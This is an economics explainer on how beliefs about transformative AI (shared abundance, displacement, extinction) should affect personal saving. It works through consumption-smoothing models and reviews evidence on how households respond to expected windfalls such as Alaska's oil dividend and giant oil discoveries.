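# How individuals should save and spend if they believe transformative AI is near

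## The saving decision and the theory behind it

People who expect artificial intelligence to transform the economy within a decade or two disagree about how much to save. Some save less, or tell others to. Elon Musk advises people to forget about a retirement fund because, he says, AI will make everyone rich (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Elon Musk says saving for retirement is irrelevant*). The AI researcher Nate Soares no longer pays into a retirement account because he expects AI to end humanity, according to Esposito in *A former Google engineer is so sure AI will destroy humanity*. Others with similar forecasts save more. Benjamin Todd, a founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, argued for this because investment returns could be enormous and money may one day buy things that nobody can buy now (Future of Life Institute podcast, *Reasoning, Robots, and How to Prepare for AGI (with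 Benjamin Todd)*). When Annapurna (2026) asked *Has anyone here stopped saving for retirement?* on the forum LessWrong, both people who replied argued for continuing to save.

Each of these positions combines a forecast with a rule for turning it into a saving rate. The forecasts differ a great deal, but the rule, which economists have developed over about seventy years, is much less controversial.

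### Transformative AI and its four outcomes

Transformative AI means AI that changes the economy on the scale of the industrial revolution, by making growth many times faster, replacing most human labour, or both. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025) models how households save ahead of such a change when they don't know when it will come. In the model, productivity grows faster once the technology exists, and AI labour displaces human labour.

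Many writers speak of artificial general intelligence (AGI) instead. In the discussion under *Eleven Practical Ways to Prepare for AGI*, a LessWrong post, the term means AI that at least matches educated people on every measurable cognitive task. This definition describes what AI can do, but a household budget depends on wages, prices and returns. If firms adopted very capable AI slowly, all of these would stay roughly the same for years.

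Four outcomes cover most of what people in this debate expect. Under *ordinary growth*, the economy stays roughly as it is, with careers, pensions and modest returns. Under *shared abundance*, everyone becomes rich regardless of what they own, perhaps because goods become very cheap or because governments distribute the proceeds. Under *displacement*, wages collapse and income depends on what people own, and under *extinction*, no one survives.

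In *Motivations and incentives around AGI*, Mironov (2026) divides the possible futures in nearly the same way and gives advice for each: enjoy life if everyone will die, wait if utopia is coming, and earn as much as possible if only owners of capital will prosper. Mironov calls this division rough (it leaves out worlds with many competing AGIs, for instance) and adds that nobody knows which world they are in, so a sensible plan has to combine the advice.

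AI could displace workers and lower their wages, even though past growth has usually raised wages. *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI* argues that AI makes capital (factories, data centres and software, and the money that pays for them) an increasingly general substitute for human work. Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* adds that workers need equipment, and some equipment, such as a railway network, takes far longer to expand than the supply of computers that run AI workers. If the supply of labour grows much faster than the supply of equipment, each additional worker adds less to output, and wages fall for humans and machines alike.

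These outcomes can overlap. A country where wages collapse but the government pays everyone a generous income has displacement in its labour market but something close to shared abundance in its household budgets, which are what matter to a saver.

### Why people spread their spending over time

An extra dollar does more good for someone who has little to spend than for someone who has a lot. Economists call the extra wellbeing from one more dollar of spending its marginal utility, and they assume it falls as spending rises. Suppose a person plans to spend $140 this year and $60 next year. By moving a dollar from this year to next, they give up a minor pleasure to pay for something more pressing. Each further dollar they move brings a slightly smaller gain, until they are spending $100 in both years and moving more would no longer help.

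This is consumption smoothing, which means moving money between good and bad times so that the last dollar spent does about as much good in each. Bernheim, Forni and colleagues (2000), in *An Economic Approach to Setting Retirement Saving Goals*, derive the principle this way and treat it as the central purpose of saving. They contrast it with the planner's rule of thumb that retirement income should replace 70% of earnings. A household that follows such a rule smooths its saving instead of its spending, and its living standard may rise or fall sharply at retirement. The rule also doesn't account for beliefs about the future, so the target stays at 70% even for someone who comes to expect riches or ruin.

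In 1954, Franco Modigliani and Richard Brumberg applied the idea of smoothing spending to a person's whole life. In their life-cycle model, as Horwich (2022) summarises it in *The complex economics of growing old*, people borrow when young, earn and save in middle age, and spend their savings after they retire. Their spending stays fairly level even as their income rises and falls.

Milton Friedman reached a similar conclusion in 1957 by splitting income into two parts. Permanent income is what a person would expect to earn in a normal year, and transitory income is any temporary gain or loss, such as a lottery prize or the wages lost during a spell without work. Spending should follow permanent income. If we ignore interest, a person with thirty years to live can spend an extra $1,000 a year from a one-off bonus of $30,000, but an extra $30,000 a year from a raise of $30,000 a year that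 lasts all thirty years.

Robert Hall reasoned in 1978 that if people already use everything they know about their future income when they decide what to spend today, only surprises should change their spending later. He tested this on postwar American data. As the theory requires, past income did not help predict later changes in spending, but past share prices did, so the data only partly supported the theory.

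Hall's point implies that people should adjust their spending as soon as they change their minds about how AI will affect their finances, rather than waiting for the effects to arrive. On this theory, someone who becomes convinced in 2026 that everyone will be rich in 2036 should start spending more in 2026, and someone who becomes convinced that wages will vanish in 2036 should cut back in 2026.

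### The Euler equation and curvature

The theory reduces to one condition, which economists call the Euler equation. Under the best plan, spending a dollar today is worth as much to the person as saving it and spending it later, along with the return it has earned. Otherwise, the person could do better by shifting a dollar to whichever use is worth more.

In symbols, let c₀ be spending now and c₁ spending later, let R be the amount that one saved dollar grows into after inflation, and let u′(c) be the marginal utility of a dollar when spending is c. Then:

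u′(c₀) = R × u′(c₁)

An impatient person, who cares less about later wellbeing only because it is later, would multiply the right-hand side by a number below one. *The Life Cycle Model Is (Almost) Ready for Prime Time*, a recent attempt to build a model that financial advisers could use, sets that number to one, as do the calculations below.

What remains is to say how fast marginal utility falls. The usual choice is

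u(c) = c^(1−γ) / (1−γ), which gives u′(c) = 1/c^γ

where γ (gamma) is the curvature. At γ = 1 the formula for u breaks down and the logarithm takes its place. Both *The Life Cycle Model Is (Almost) Ready for Prime Time* and *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* use this family of functions, under other Greek letters, and many papers call the same number relative risk aversion. It has a simple reading. Halve a person's spending and the value of an extra dollar rises by a factor of 2^γ: it doubles at γ = 1, quadruples at γ = 2 and grows sixteenfold at γ = 4.

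Putting this into the Euler equation gives c₁/c₀ = R^(1/γ), which shows how curvature affects the timing of spending. Suppose a saved dollar grows to 1.5 dollars. A person with γ = 1 plans to spend 50% more later than now, compared with 22% more at γ = 2 and only 11% more at γ = 4. People with high curvature dislike uneven spending so much that a good return does little to make them postpone consumption. Economists call 1/γ the elasticity of intertemporal substitution, which measures how willing a person is to shift spending over time when the return changes.

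The parameter γ governs both how much a person minds ups and downs over time and how much they mind gambles. Someone might mind gambles much more than ups and downs, and more elaborate utility functions use a separate parameter for each. Estimates of γ vary widely with the method. Models of household saving often use values between 1 and 4, and 2 is convenient because it keeps the algebra short.

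### The running example

A person earns 100 now and saves s. Later, the person spends R times s plus outside income y, which is future income that arrives whether or not they saved, such as wages, pensions and government payments. The person is not impatient, and γ = 2.

In the ordinary-growth case, y = 40 and R = 1.5. The 40 could be a state pension plus a little part-time work. A return factor of 1.5 is about 2% a year above inflation for twenty years.

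Spending now is 100 − s and spending later is 40 + 1.5s. With γ = 2, marginal utility is one divided by the square of spending, so the Euler equation reads:

1/(100 − s)² = 1.5/(40 + 1.5s)²

Both spending levels are positive, so it is safe to take the square root of each side:

1/(100 − s) = 1.225/(40 + 1.5s)

Multiplying out gives:

40 + 1.5s = 1.225 × (100 − s) = 122.5 − 1.225s

Collecting the terms in s gives 2.725s = 82.5, and therefore s ≈ 30.3.

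The person saves about 30, spending 69.7 now and 85.4 later. Later spending is 22% higher, which matches the formula for γ = 2.

Trying other values of s shows why 30.3 is the best choice. If the person saved only 20, they would spend 80 now and 70 later, and one more dollar saved would do almost twice as much good as it would if spent today. If they saved 50, they would spend 50 now and 115 later, and the last dollar saved would do a little over a quarter of the good it could have done today.

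The same steps work for any outside income and any return, and they lead to:

s = (100√R − y) / (R + √R)

The example is useful for comparisons, because changing y or R shows whether a belief about AI raises or lowers saving, and roughly by how much. The 30% is not a recommended saving rate. The example divides life into two periods of equal length, while a real career is usually longer than the retirement it pays for, and it ignores taxes, children and any wealth the person already has.

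### When later income is uncertain

So far, the person knows they will receive 40 later. Few people who think about transformative AI know their future income with such certainty, and uncertainty changes how much they should save even when their average future income stays the same.

Suppose that outside income, instead of being a certain 40, will be either 20 or 60 with equal chances. If the person still saves 30.3, later spending will be either 65.4 or 105.4, instead of 85.4. The drop to 65.4 raises the value of a dollar by more than the rise to 105.4 lowers it, so on average a later dollar is worth 18% more than it was when income was certain. To balance the Euler equation again, the person has to save 32.7. If the two possible incomes are 0 and 80, which also average 40, saving rises to 38.5.

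Economists call the extra amount precautionary saving. Hayne Leland showed in 1968 that a dislike of risk isn't enough to produce it. Marginal utility must also rise ever more steeply as spending falls, which is the lopsidedness in the example. If marginal utility fell along a straight line, the good and bad cases would cancel out and uncertainty would leave saving unchanged. In 1990 Miles Kimball named this property prudence and introduced a measure of it. For the utility functions above, relative prudence is γ + 1, so anyone with γ = 2 is both averse to risk and prudent, and these functions don't allow one without the other.

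Hedging against an uncertain future is one reason to save, and confident forecasts of riches or ruin leave it out. Allison Schrager, a columnist who disputes Musk's advice, says in a column that Jewish World Review reprinted that hedging is the whole purpose of saving. That goes too far, because the person in the running example saves 30.3 with no uncertainty at all.

Old people in America seem to save for this reason. In the basic life-cycle model they spend down their wealth, but Horwich describes research by the economist Mariacristina De Nardi and co-authors in which the median middle-income couple keeps building wealth well into its eighties. Medical bills explain part of this. At 70, Americans face an average of $122,000 in remaining medical spending, with a 5% chance of more than $300,000. Survey answers are also consistent with this motive. *The Life Cycle Model Is (Almost) Ready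 for Prime Time* reports that when the Federal Reserve asks retirees for their most important reason to save, the dominant answer is "Liquidity / The Future".

The role of bequests is less clear. De Nardi's group finds that the wish to leave money leads high-income couples to build 34% more wealth than they otherwise would. *The Life Cycle Model Is (Almost) Ready for Prime Time* objects that bequests rank very low when people list their reasons for saving, and suggests that people may value owning wealth for its own sake. On either account, the basic model understates how much wealth people want to hold. It is better at showing whether a change in circumstances should raise or lower saving than at showing how much to save.

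Christopher Carroll's work on buffer-stock saving in the 1990s describes impatient consumers who would like to spend ahead of their income but are cautious because they face some chance of earning nothing for a while. They settle on a target ratio of wealth to income, save when they are below it and spend freely when they are above it. Someone with two months of expenses in the bank is mostly guarding against an ordinary layoff, so a forecast about the 2040s should matter little to that part of their saving and more to any money beyond the buffer.

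### When nobody will lend

Smoothing also implies that a person who expects to be much richer later should want to borrow now. In the formula, at R = 1.5, s turns negative once outside income passes about 122. But Bernheim and colleagues note that lenders are often reluctant to lend without security, so households with fast-growing incomes may have to let their spending rise with their pay. *The Life Cycle Model Is (Almost) Ready for Prime Time* rules out debt altogether.

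A limit on spending future income before it arrives is called a borrowing constraint. In the running example, s cannot fall below zero, however rich the person expects to become, because banks won't lend against a forecast of shared abundance. Someone who expects abundance can stop adding to their savings and spend what they already have, but most people can't go further than that. No similar constraint limits saving more, so a frightened person can keep cutting back until they are buying only necessities.

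### What decides the direction

How much a person should save depends partly on how much later income they will have without savings. In the running example, saving falls by about 3.7 for every 10 of guaranteed outside income a person gains, and rises by the same amount for every 10 they lose. Shared abundance and displacement have their most strongly opposed effects here, since shared abundance could make this outside income, y, large and displacement could take most of it away.

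The life-cycle model already accounts for ordinary mortality by multiplying later wellbeing by the chance of living to enjoy it. Extinction risk enters the same way, multiplying the right-hand side of the Euler equation by a number below one, and so reduces the expected benefit of every dollar saved.

The saving decision also depends on what savings will earn and buy. A high return makes each saved dollar more productive, but it also means a person needs to save fewer dollars to be comfortable later. Doubling R from 1.5 to 3 lowers saving in the running example from 30.3 to about 28, but with γ = 1 it raises saving from 36.7 to 43.3.

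## If you expect to be much richer

Elon Musk advises people to stop saving because he expects machines to produce so much that everyone could have whatever they wanted. On a podcast in January 2026, Quiroz-Gutierrez reports, he told listeners not to worry about "squirreling money away for retirement in 10 or 20 years". He expects AI to surpass the combined intelligence of all humans by 2030 and humanoid robots to eventually outnumber people. He also predicts that within five years even people without savings will get better medical care than anyone can buy today.

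In January, Elon Musk said that retirement saving would be irrelevant "if any of the things that we've said are true", but he gave no date for when people could stop (Pavithran, *Elon Musk's bold AI prediction*). By 29 October he had dropped the condition, writing on X, "Saving money for the distant future is pointless," and citing the arrival of "super intelligent abundance" (Landymore, 2026, *Elon Musk, Who is Hoarding Nearly a Trillion Dollars, Says Saving Money*).

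Abundance could reach households through lower prices, which Elon Musk has predicted, or through payments, which he has proposed. In June he said that output would outgrow the money supply until money stopped being relevant (Rogelberg, 2026). In April he called for a "universal high income" paid by cheque from the federal government (The Washington Times, 2026).

*Eleven Practical Ways to Prepare for AGI* has a shorter argument that doesn't depend on robots outnumbering people. AGI will probably turn out very well or very badly. If it goes well, a family that skips a trip to Italy today will be so rich in 2040 that the money they saved will hardly improve their lives. If it goes badly, they may be dead, so in either case they should take the trip now. The post concludes that people in their thirties or younger will usually do better spending a dollar today than saving it until after 2050,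 though it warns against maxing out credit cards.

The argument assumes that AGI arrives within about a decade, that the result is extreme, and that the riches reach people whatever they have saved. It also assumes that the marginal utility of money falls as people get richer, though new goods could slow that fall by giving the rich new reasons to want money. The argument is weakest in considering only two outcomes, because the family could also be alive and poor in 2040, in a world that is rich on average.

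### How strong the case is if the riches are shared

If the premises hold, the case is very strong. Suppose the person in the running example will later receive outside income of 1,000. Suppose also that a saved dollar grows to 5 dollars, because an economy that grows this fast probably pays investors well. The formula from the ordinary-growth case gives:

s = (100 × √5 − 1,000) / (5 + √5) = −776.4 / 7.236 ≈ −107

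The best plan is to borrow 107 and spend 207 now, then repay 537 later, leaving 463 to spend. No lender would allow this, so the person saves nothing and spends 100 now and 1,000 later.

Even if they save nothing, they would gain a lot by moving money from the future to the present. A dollar does 100 times as much good when they are spending 100 as when they are spending 1,000, so even with a fivefold return on savings, a dollar spent today is worth 20 times as much as one saved. With logarithmic utility it is still worth twice as much, so the conclusion doesn't depend on high curvature.

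At R = 5, saving stops once outside income reaches about 224, which is well below 1,000 but higher than the 122 needed at the ordinary return.

### Riches that come only through savings

If this person had no outside income but each saved dollar still grew to 5 dollars, they would also expect to be richer than they are today, but they should save about 31. They would save 45 at a return of 1.5, so more than tripling the return lowers their saving by less than a third.

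To see why, suppose R rises from 1.5 to 5 before the person who saves 45 can change their plan. Each saved dollar now buys 3.33 times as much later, which makes saving more attractive (the substitution effect). But the person will also be spending 3.33 times as much later, so each dollar they spend then does less good (the income effect). With γ = 2, it does 1/3.33², or about one eleventh, as much good as before. The income effect is stronger here, so saving a dollar does only 3.33 × 1/3.33² ≈ 0.3 times as much good as spending it today. The person therefore saves less, until saving another dollar does as much good as spending it.

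With logarithmic utility, the value of a later dollar falls by a factor of 3.33, which exactly cancels the higher return, so the person saves 50 whatever R is. When γ is below 1, the value falls by less than the return rises, so the person saves more. Someone with such a low γ hardly minds lean years now if very good years follow, and a high return makes that trade attractive.

For a person with no outside income, the saving rule is s = 100 / (1 + R^(1−1/γ)), which gives:

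| Curvature (γ) | Saving at R = 1.5 | Saving at R = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 60 | 83 |
| 1 | 50 | 50 |
| 2 | 45 | 31 |
| 4 | 42 | 23 |

All of these people still save, because they have no later income and would have nothing to live on later if they saved nothing, however high the return. The person with γ = 2 would need each dollar saved to grow to about 119 dollars to spend 1,000 later from savings alone. Even then they would save 8.4, whereas the person who gets the same 1,000 as outside income saves nothing.

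Outside income also weakens the income effect, because a pension doesn't grow when investment returns rise. So a person with logarithmic utility and a pension of 40 saves more when the return rises, while the same person without a pension doesn't change their saving.

Falling prices, which Musk also predicts, raise both outside income and the return on savings in real terms. Suppose prices drop by nine tenths and the person's pension of 40 stays the same in dollars. The pension then buys what 400 buys today, and each saved dollar, which would have grown to 1.5, buys what 15 dollars buy today. The best plan is to save almost nothing. But someone with no pension gets only the higher return, and should still save about 20. So even if goods become nearly free, a person needs some income to buy them, unless they are so cheap that somebody gives them away.

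### Who would pay, and how much

Most people's outside income could reach these levels only if somebody decided to pay them the money. In an essay described by Fortune (2026), the venture capitalist Vinod Khosla argues that producing abundance does not guarantee the political will to share it.

Pavithran notes that it is unclear how governments would fund Musk's universal high income or set its level. Musk's only economic argument is that output will grow faster than the money supply, so the cheques won't cause inflation. Karl Widerquist, a philosopher who has advocated a universal basic income for decades, replies in *What Elon Musk Gets Right and Wrong About Universal Basic Income* that nobody can rely on output doing that every year. At some point the government would have to tax richer people to keep their spending down, and Musk doesn't mention taxes.

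Widerquist does think that payments are affordable. He and the economist Jack Rossbach estimate that a basic income just large enough to end official poverty in the United States would cost 2.67% of GDP, compared with more than 9% half a century ago. But Sanjeev Sanyal, a former economic adviser to India's finance ministry, wrote that Musk's scheme would bankrupt any government that tried it, according to Fox Business' *Elon Musk backs 'universal high income' to combat AI job losses*. Sanyal also rejects the forecast of abundance, though, so he is describing what the cheques would do to an ordinary economy. In an economy several times larger, governments would have far more to tax. Widerquist and Rossbach's estimate is better evidence about what is possible, but it is for an income at the poverty line, well short of what most workers would need before they could stop saving.

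The most detailed American proposal is much smaller than that. In June 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders published a bill that would require AI companies with more than $200 million in annual sales to make a one-time transfer of half their stock to a public fund. According to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026), the fund could pay out 5% of the stock's average value each year, and Sanders estimates that the first dividends would be about $1,000 per person. The fund couldn't sell its shares, so the money would have to come from company dividends, and Sanders admits that many AI companies make no profit yet. Roll Call judged the bill unlikely to pass a Republican Congress. It could also face constitutional challenges, according to a congressional report cited in IANS's *US bill seeks 50 pc stake in AI companies* (2026).

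In the running example, at the ordinary return, a reliable $1,000 a year would justify saving roughly $370 a year less. Someone who earns $60,000 and expects a pension of $24,000 would need another $49,500 a year, about fifty times the Sanders dividend, before their best saving rate fell to zero. The dividend could grow that much if AI companies became fifty times as valuable and raised their payouts to match, which some people who expect transformative AI would not rule out. Congress would also have to pass the bill, and later Congresses would have to leave the fund alone.

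The companies' own offers are smaller still. In October, Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) committed 5% of the company's shares to a new fund, subject to stockholder approval. The board may add 2% each time the company's value rises by half above a set baseline. The initial 5% is worth $50 billion for every trillion dollars of the company's value, or about $150 per American if the fund gave it all away at once. Anthropic says only that it might explore direct payments, and only to "specific populations". Musk has promised every child in America one SpaceX share next year, according to The National's *Anthropic commits 5% stake to 'public benefit fund' amid growing AI backlash* (2026). A share was worth $150 when trading opened in June.

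Sharing has more political support than you might expect from these sums. Donald Trump has said that the public could receive "pieces" of AI companies, and Morales (2026), in *Bernie Sanders files bill proposing 50% public ownership of US AI firms*, reports that Vice President JD Vance prefers this kind of "pre-distribution" to handing out cash. OpenAI has proposed a public wealth fund that would give every citizen a stake. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has written that lasting displacement would probably require long-term income support, which governments could fund by taxing the relevant companies or raising capital gains tax. This support makes some sharing more likely, but households can't yet budget for a dependable amount from any of these plans.

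The economist Ioana Marinescu, who has studied basic income as a response to AI, worries that the winners will refuse to pay once they know they have won. She told Fortune that nobody yet knows exactly who will win and who will lose. If she is right, an agreement to share the gains is easier to reach before AI makes some people rich than after, and savers should give much more weight to a law already in force than to a promise to share later.

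Government payments may also depend on where a person lives. A commenter under *Eleven Practical Ways to Prepare for AGI* points out that most countries have no major AI company to tax, so their governments might pay far less than America's. Varghese, in *If AI makes us richer, can you afford to save less?*, writes for people who work in the United Arab Emirates and plan to retire elsewhere. He asks which country would pay them, whether they would qualify, how much they would get and when payments would start. A British investment minister has said his government is weighing a basic income for workers in industries that AI may shrink. Such a scheme would leave out anyone who had already retired or moved abroad.

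### When the payments would start

Even generous public payments can come too late. Suppose someone stops work in 2035 and needs $40,000 a year from savings for 25 years. Ignoring returns, they need $1 million. If they knew that public payments would cover everything from 2045, they would need only $400,000 for the first ten years. Someone who expects shared abundance can't justify saving any less than this when the money is ten years away. If the payments started five years late, the person would be $200,000 short, at an age when few people can go back to work.

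Many households would run out of money much sooner. Quiroz-Gutierrez cites a Federal Reserve survey in which only 55% of American adults said they had three months of expenses saved. Expecting to be rich in the 2040s would not help the other 45% pay their bills if they were laid off next spring.

Prices and pay may also change at different times. Varghese imagines a worker whose bills fall by 100 dirhams a month because of AI, but whose pay falls by 400 because their employer gives them fewer shifts, leaving them 300 dirhams worse off. He adds that people have to choose how much to save while they are still earning. By the time they know what rent and care will cost in retirement, they may have only a few working years left to catch up.

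### How economists and retirement specialists have replied

Most replies to Musk dispute his forecast but not his logic. The fullest is Allison Schrager's column, which Advisor Perspectives also carried. She argues that if AI resembles railways or electricity, growth will stay modest (it averaged just under 2% a year between 1850 and 1929) and markets won't rise enough to make up for how little Americans have saved. If AI disappoints, she expects data centres to lose money and share prices to fall for years, so people would clearly need savings. She agrees that saving is useless if AI kills everyone, but she doesn't think anyone should plan around that.

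In her best case, AI speeds up innovation. She says people should save even then, because a cure for cancer would give them more years of retirement to pay for, and because human carers would probably earn higher wages. This is a good reply to someone who expects fast growth and rising share prices. It doesn't answer Musk, because in her best case nobody gets a guaranteed income and care still costs money. With a guaranteed income of 1,000, the person in the running example could pay for a much longer retirement without any savings.

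Retirement researchers are more worried about what happens to people who take the advice and turn out to be wrong. Olivia Mitchell of the Wharton School calls the advice risky and potentially damaging, according to the Pension Research Council's *Why Optimism Isn't a Retirement Strategy* (2026). Geoffrey Sanzenbacher of Boston College says that most Americans should ignore Musk, and that his message is especially dangerous because Social Security, the American state pension, faces a shortfall and is likely to be cut (reported in Briefly's *Elon Musk said retirement savings 'won't matter' in 20 years*). If the outside income of 40 in the ordinary-growth case shrank to 32, the person would need to save 33 instead of 30. Musk predicts that outside income will rise, but the one large payment older Americans already count on may fall, at least for the next few years.

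Financial planners agree with the researchers, but their agreement is weaker evidence because they make their living from people who save. GOBankingRates' *Elon Musk Says You Don't Need To Worry About Saving for Retirement* quotes several. Danny Ray, who founded a life insurance firm, accepts that automation might make gadgets and clothes cheaper but doubts it will do the same for housing and health care. Nicholas Juhle, an investment manager, says Musk's advice is easy to give for a man worth nearly $800 billion. Musk's wealth doesn't make his forecast wrong, but if it is wrong, ordinary savers who followed his advice could lose their retirement, a risk Musk doesn't face.

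### What to buy now and what to leave until later

People who accept part of the case for spending more still have to decide what to spend the money on, and the Italy-trip argument doesn't settle that. Suppose the family will be ten times richer in 2040. With γ = 2, giving up a dollar then will reduce their wellbeing by only a hundredth as much as giving one up today. If they would enjoy the trip just as much in 2040, they should go then, when they will barely notice the price, and use today's money for something that can't wait. The reason to go now is that they might enjoy it less later or be unable to go.

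Whether an experience can wait usually depends on the people involved. *Eleven Practical Ways to Prepare for AGI* advises readers to prioritize time with elderly relatives over hiking in the Andes, because most people now in their eighties and nineties won't live long enough to benefit from better medicine. By the same reasoning, a trip to Italy with an 85-year-old grandmother should happen this year, while a trip with a healthy 30-year-old friend can wait. Visits to parents, time off while children are small, and travel that needs good knees also shouldn't be put off.

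Some of the post's other advice is the opposite. It tells readers not to rush into having children, because fertility medicine will make childbearing about as routine for women in their forties as it is for women in their thirties today. If those advances don't come in time, someone who waited may not be able to have children at all. A person who wants children and can afford them now should base the timing on age, whatever they think about AI. Treating a worsening health problem is similarly time-sensitive.

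Gadgets, software and routine professional work are better things to wait for, since machines may soon do that work for much less. Someone with a working laptop and a vague plan to pay for a custom-built website loses little by waiting a few years to replace the laptop or order the site. Housing is different. Varghese writes that robots may make construction cheaper, but rent near a particular school or workplace depends on how many homes are there and how many people want them. Human care could also become more expensive if Schrager is right about carers' wages. Spending money set aside for housing or care because "everything will be cheaper" is therefore risky, since those prices are the least likely to fall.

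Purchases that can't wait often cost little compared with a retirement fund. For someone who earns $60,000 a year, a $6,000 family trip is 0.5% of twenty years' earnings. If they pay for it out of savings, their later spending in the ordinary-growth case drops from 85.4 to 84.7. Taking such a trip every other year would lower it to 77.9, and not saving at all would lower it to 40.

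## How households behave before an expected windfall

In theory, someone who comes to expect a windfall should start spending more right away, and should not change their spending again when the money arrives. Economists can't yet test this on AI windfalls, but they have tested it on other money that people knew was coming, including annual oil dividends and income from oil fields that took years to develop.

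Many of the tests measure the marginal propensity to consume, the share of an extra dollar that people spend within a stated time. If people plan ahead, this share should be close to zero when an expected payment arrives, because they have already adjusted their spending.

### Payments with a known date

Alaska invests its oil revenue in a fund and pays a dividend every October to almost everyone in the state, including children. The dividend was $1,281 a person in 2010. The state calculates it with a public formula based on five years of the fund's income. Local newspapers forecast the amount well in advance, and the state announces the exact figure in September. An Alaskan who plans ahead would spread the money over the whole year, so spending should not jump when it arrives.

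In 2003 the economist Chang-Tai Hsieh used a national household survey covering 1980 to 2001 to look for a jump in Alaskans' spending when the state's annual Permanent Fund dividend arrived, and found almost none. Other economists took this as evidence that people plan well for large, regular payments, even if they don't for small or unusual ones. *Excess Sensitivity of High-Income Consumers* (Kueng, 2018) did find a jump, using records from a personal finance website that tracks its users' bank accounts and credit cards. Alaskans spent an average of 25% of the dividend on services and nondurable goods such as groceries within three months of receiving it.

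The two answers differ largely because the survey measures income badly. Hsieh compared each family's dividend with its reported income, but too many families reported very small incomes, which made their dividends look far more important to their budgets than they were. *Revisiting the Response of Household Spending to the Alaska Permanent Fund Dividend* (Kueng, 2015) extended the sample and replaced income with total spending, which the survey records more accurately. The response then appeared in the survey too. A dividend equal to 10% of a household's total spending raised its nondurable spending by 1.1% to 1.6%.

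*Explaining Consumption Excess Sensitivity with Near-Rationality* (2015), an earlier version of Kueng's 2018 paper, found no rise in spending among the website's users in the months before the dividend, even in households with enough cash to spend early without borrowing. Much of the extra spending came in the first month after the payment, and people didn't cut back later to make up for it. High-income households with large liquid savings spent more than half of the dividend within three months. The website's users are not a random sample of Alaskans, but Kueng found a similar average response in the national survey after adjusting for the differences.

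Tax rebates give a similar result. In the summer of 2001, the US Treasury mailed rebates to most taxpayers, usually $300 or $600. The mailing week depended on the second-to-last digit of a person's Social Security number, so the order was random. In *Household Expenditure and the Income Tax Rebates of 2001*, Johnson, Parker and Souleles (2004) compared households that received their rebates at different times, using questions they added to the same national survey. Households spent 20% to 40% of the rebate on nondurable goods in the three months when it arrived, and about two-thirds by the end of the next three months. Those with low incomes or little cash spent a larger share. Poor Alaskans with little cash also spend a large share of their dividends, so both ends of the income range respond strongly in Alaska.

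This method can't show how much people spent when they first heard about the rebates. Everyone heard the news at about the same time, so any early spending cancels out of the comparison. The results do show that many people hadn't fully adjusted their spending by the time the cheque came.

### Spending at the announcement

Some people in Singapore started spending a government cash payment before it arrived. The government announced the payment to citizens about two months before the money went out. Agarwal and Qian (2014), in *Consumption and Debt Response to Unanticipated Income Shocks*, used bank and card records to compare citizens with foreigners living in Singapore, who did not qualify (see their earlier draft, *Consumption and Debt Response to Fiscal Stimuli*, 2013). Over the ten months after the announcement, citizens spent 80 cents for every dollar they received. About 19% of that,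 or 15 cents, was spent in the first two months, mostly on credit cards.

This is the clearest evidence that households react to news about future income, but they did not react as the life-cycle model describes. A person who spread $1,000 evenly over thirty years would spend about $28 of it in ten months, whereas the Singaporeans spent $800. They seem to have started spending a windfall a few weeks early, which is much easier than raising one's living standard because of money due in 2036. Agarwal and Qian also found that people with low credit limits or few liquid assets responded more strongly. The comparison with foreigners could mislead if foreigners changed their spending for unrelated reasons during the same months.

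Singaporeans also know decades ahead that at 55 they may withdraw between 10% and 30% of their pension savings. *Age of Decision* (Agarwal, Pan and Qian, 2016) found that bank balances rose sharply in the month people turned 55 and then fell by about a third within a year. The fall was larger among people with low incomes or little cash, and they were also more likely to start spending more on their cards. Most of the money stayed in the bank, as we would expect if people had already taken it into account. But the money was their own savings, so turning 55 gave them access to it without making them richer.

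### Oil and mineral discoveries

Giant oil discoveries are the closest parallel to a windfall from AI, because they can make a whole country richer and the money takes years to arrive. Norway made several in the North Sea in the late 1960s and early 1970s. It borrowed heavily from abroad to build oil platforms, and its national saving rate fell because people expected higher income. By 1977 its current account deficit, which is roughly the amount by which investment exceeds saving, was close to 15% of GDP. Saving recovered once large oil exports began.

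Arezki, Ramey and Sheng (2016), in *News Shocks in Open Economies*, tested whether other countries behaved the same way. They used 371 discovery events in 64 countries between 1970 and 2012, counting only fields with at least 500 million barrels of recoverable oil or the equivalent in gas. The median discovery was worth about 9% of a year's GDP, and production typically began four to six years later. Nobody can predict the exact year of a discovery, so they could compare each country with itself at other times, after removing global shocks. They also checked that earlier borrowing and investment did not predict discoveries.

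On average, national saving fell for about five years after the news and then rose. Investment started to rise after a year and peaked at about the time production began. GDP barely changed until the fifth year. These results fit the theory, but those for consumption fit less well. In the model, consumption jumps as soon as the news arrives, whereas in the data it hardly moved at first and began to rise about three years after the discovery. These estimates are so imprecise that the true path could be quite different.

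The early response was also small. At a 5% return, a windfall worth 9% of GDP could permanently fund extra spending of about 0.45% of GDP a year, but the saving rate fell by at most about 0.1% of GDP. The comparison is rough because the 9% counts revenue before oil extraction costs, but it suggests that countries spent a modest part of what they could have afforded early. Even the 0.1% may overstate the extra spending, because GDP dipped slightly after the news, and a country that earns less will save less even if it spends no more.

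National saving also combines the decisions of households, firms and governments. Arezki and colleagues found that private consumption rose somewhat after a discovery, while government consumption did not respond to the news but jumped when production began. Employment fell slightly and stayed low for more than ten years. People who expected to be richer may have chosen to work less, which is another way to enjoy wealth early. But the oil industry needs few workers for the amount it invests, so a shift towards oil could lower employment by itself.

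AI riches might be further away than oil revenue. L'Huillier, Simon and Shakhnov (2025), in *Short-Run and Long-Run News*, extended the test to giant deposits of copper, gold, uranium and other minerals, which take a median of 11 years to reach production, compared with 6 for oil and gas. Countries responded much later:

| | Oil and gas (about 6 years to production) | Minerals (about 11 years) |
|---|---|---|
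| National saving | Falls at once, recovers around the start of production | Falls after about 6 years |
| Consumption | Small, imprecise rise after 1 year | Rises after about 5 years |
| Investment | Rises after 1 year, peaks in year 5 | No change for 4 years, then rises |
| GDP | Rises from year 5 | Rises gradually, peaks in year 11 |

Mines differ from oil fields in other ways, so L'Huillier and colleagues also grouped discoveries of both kinds by the likely delay before production. They predicted the delay partly from the distance to the nearest large city, since remote sites need more roads and pipelines. Discoveries with long delays again had little effect in the first five years. The estimates for minerals are less precise than those for oil, so the researchers could have missed a small early response.

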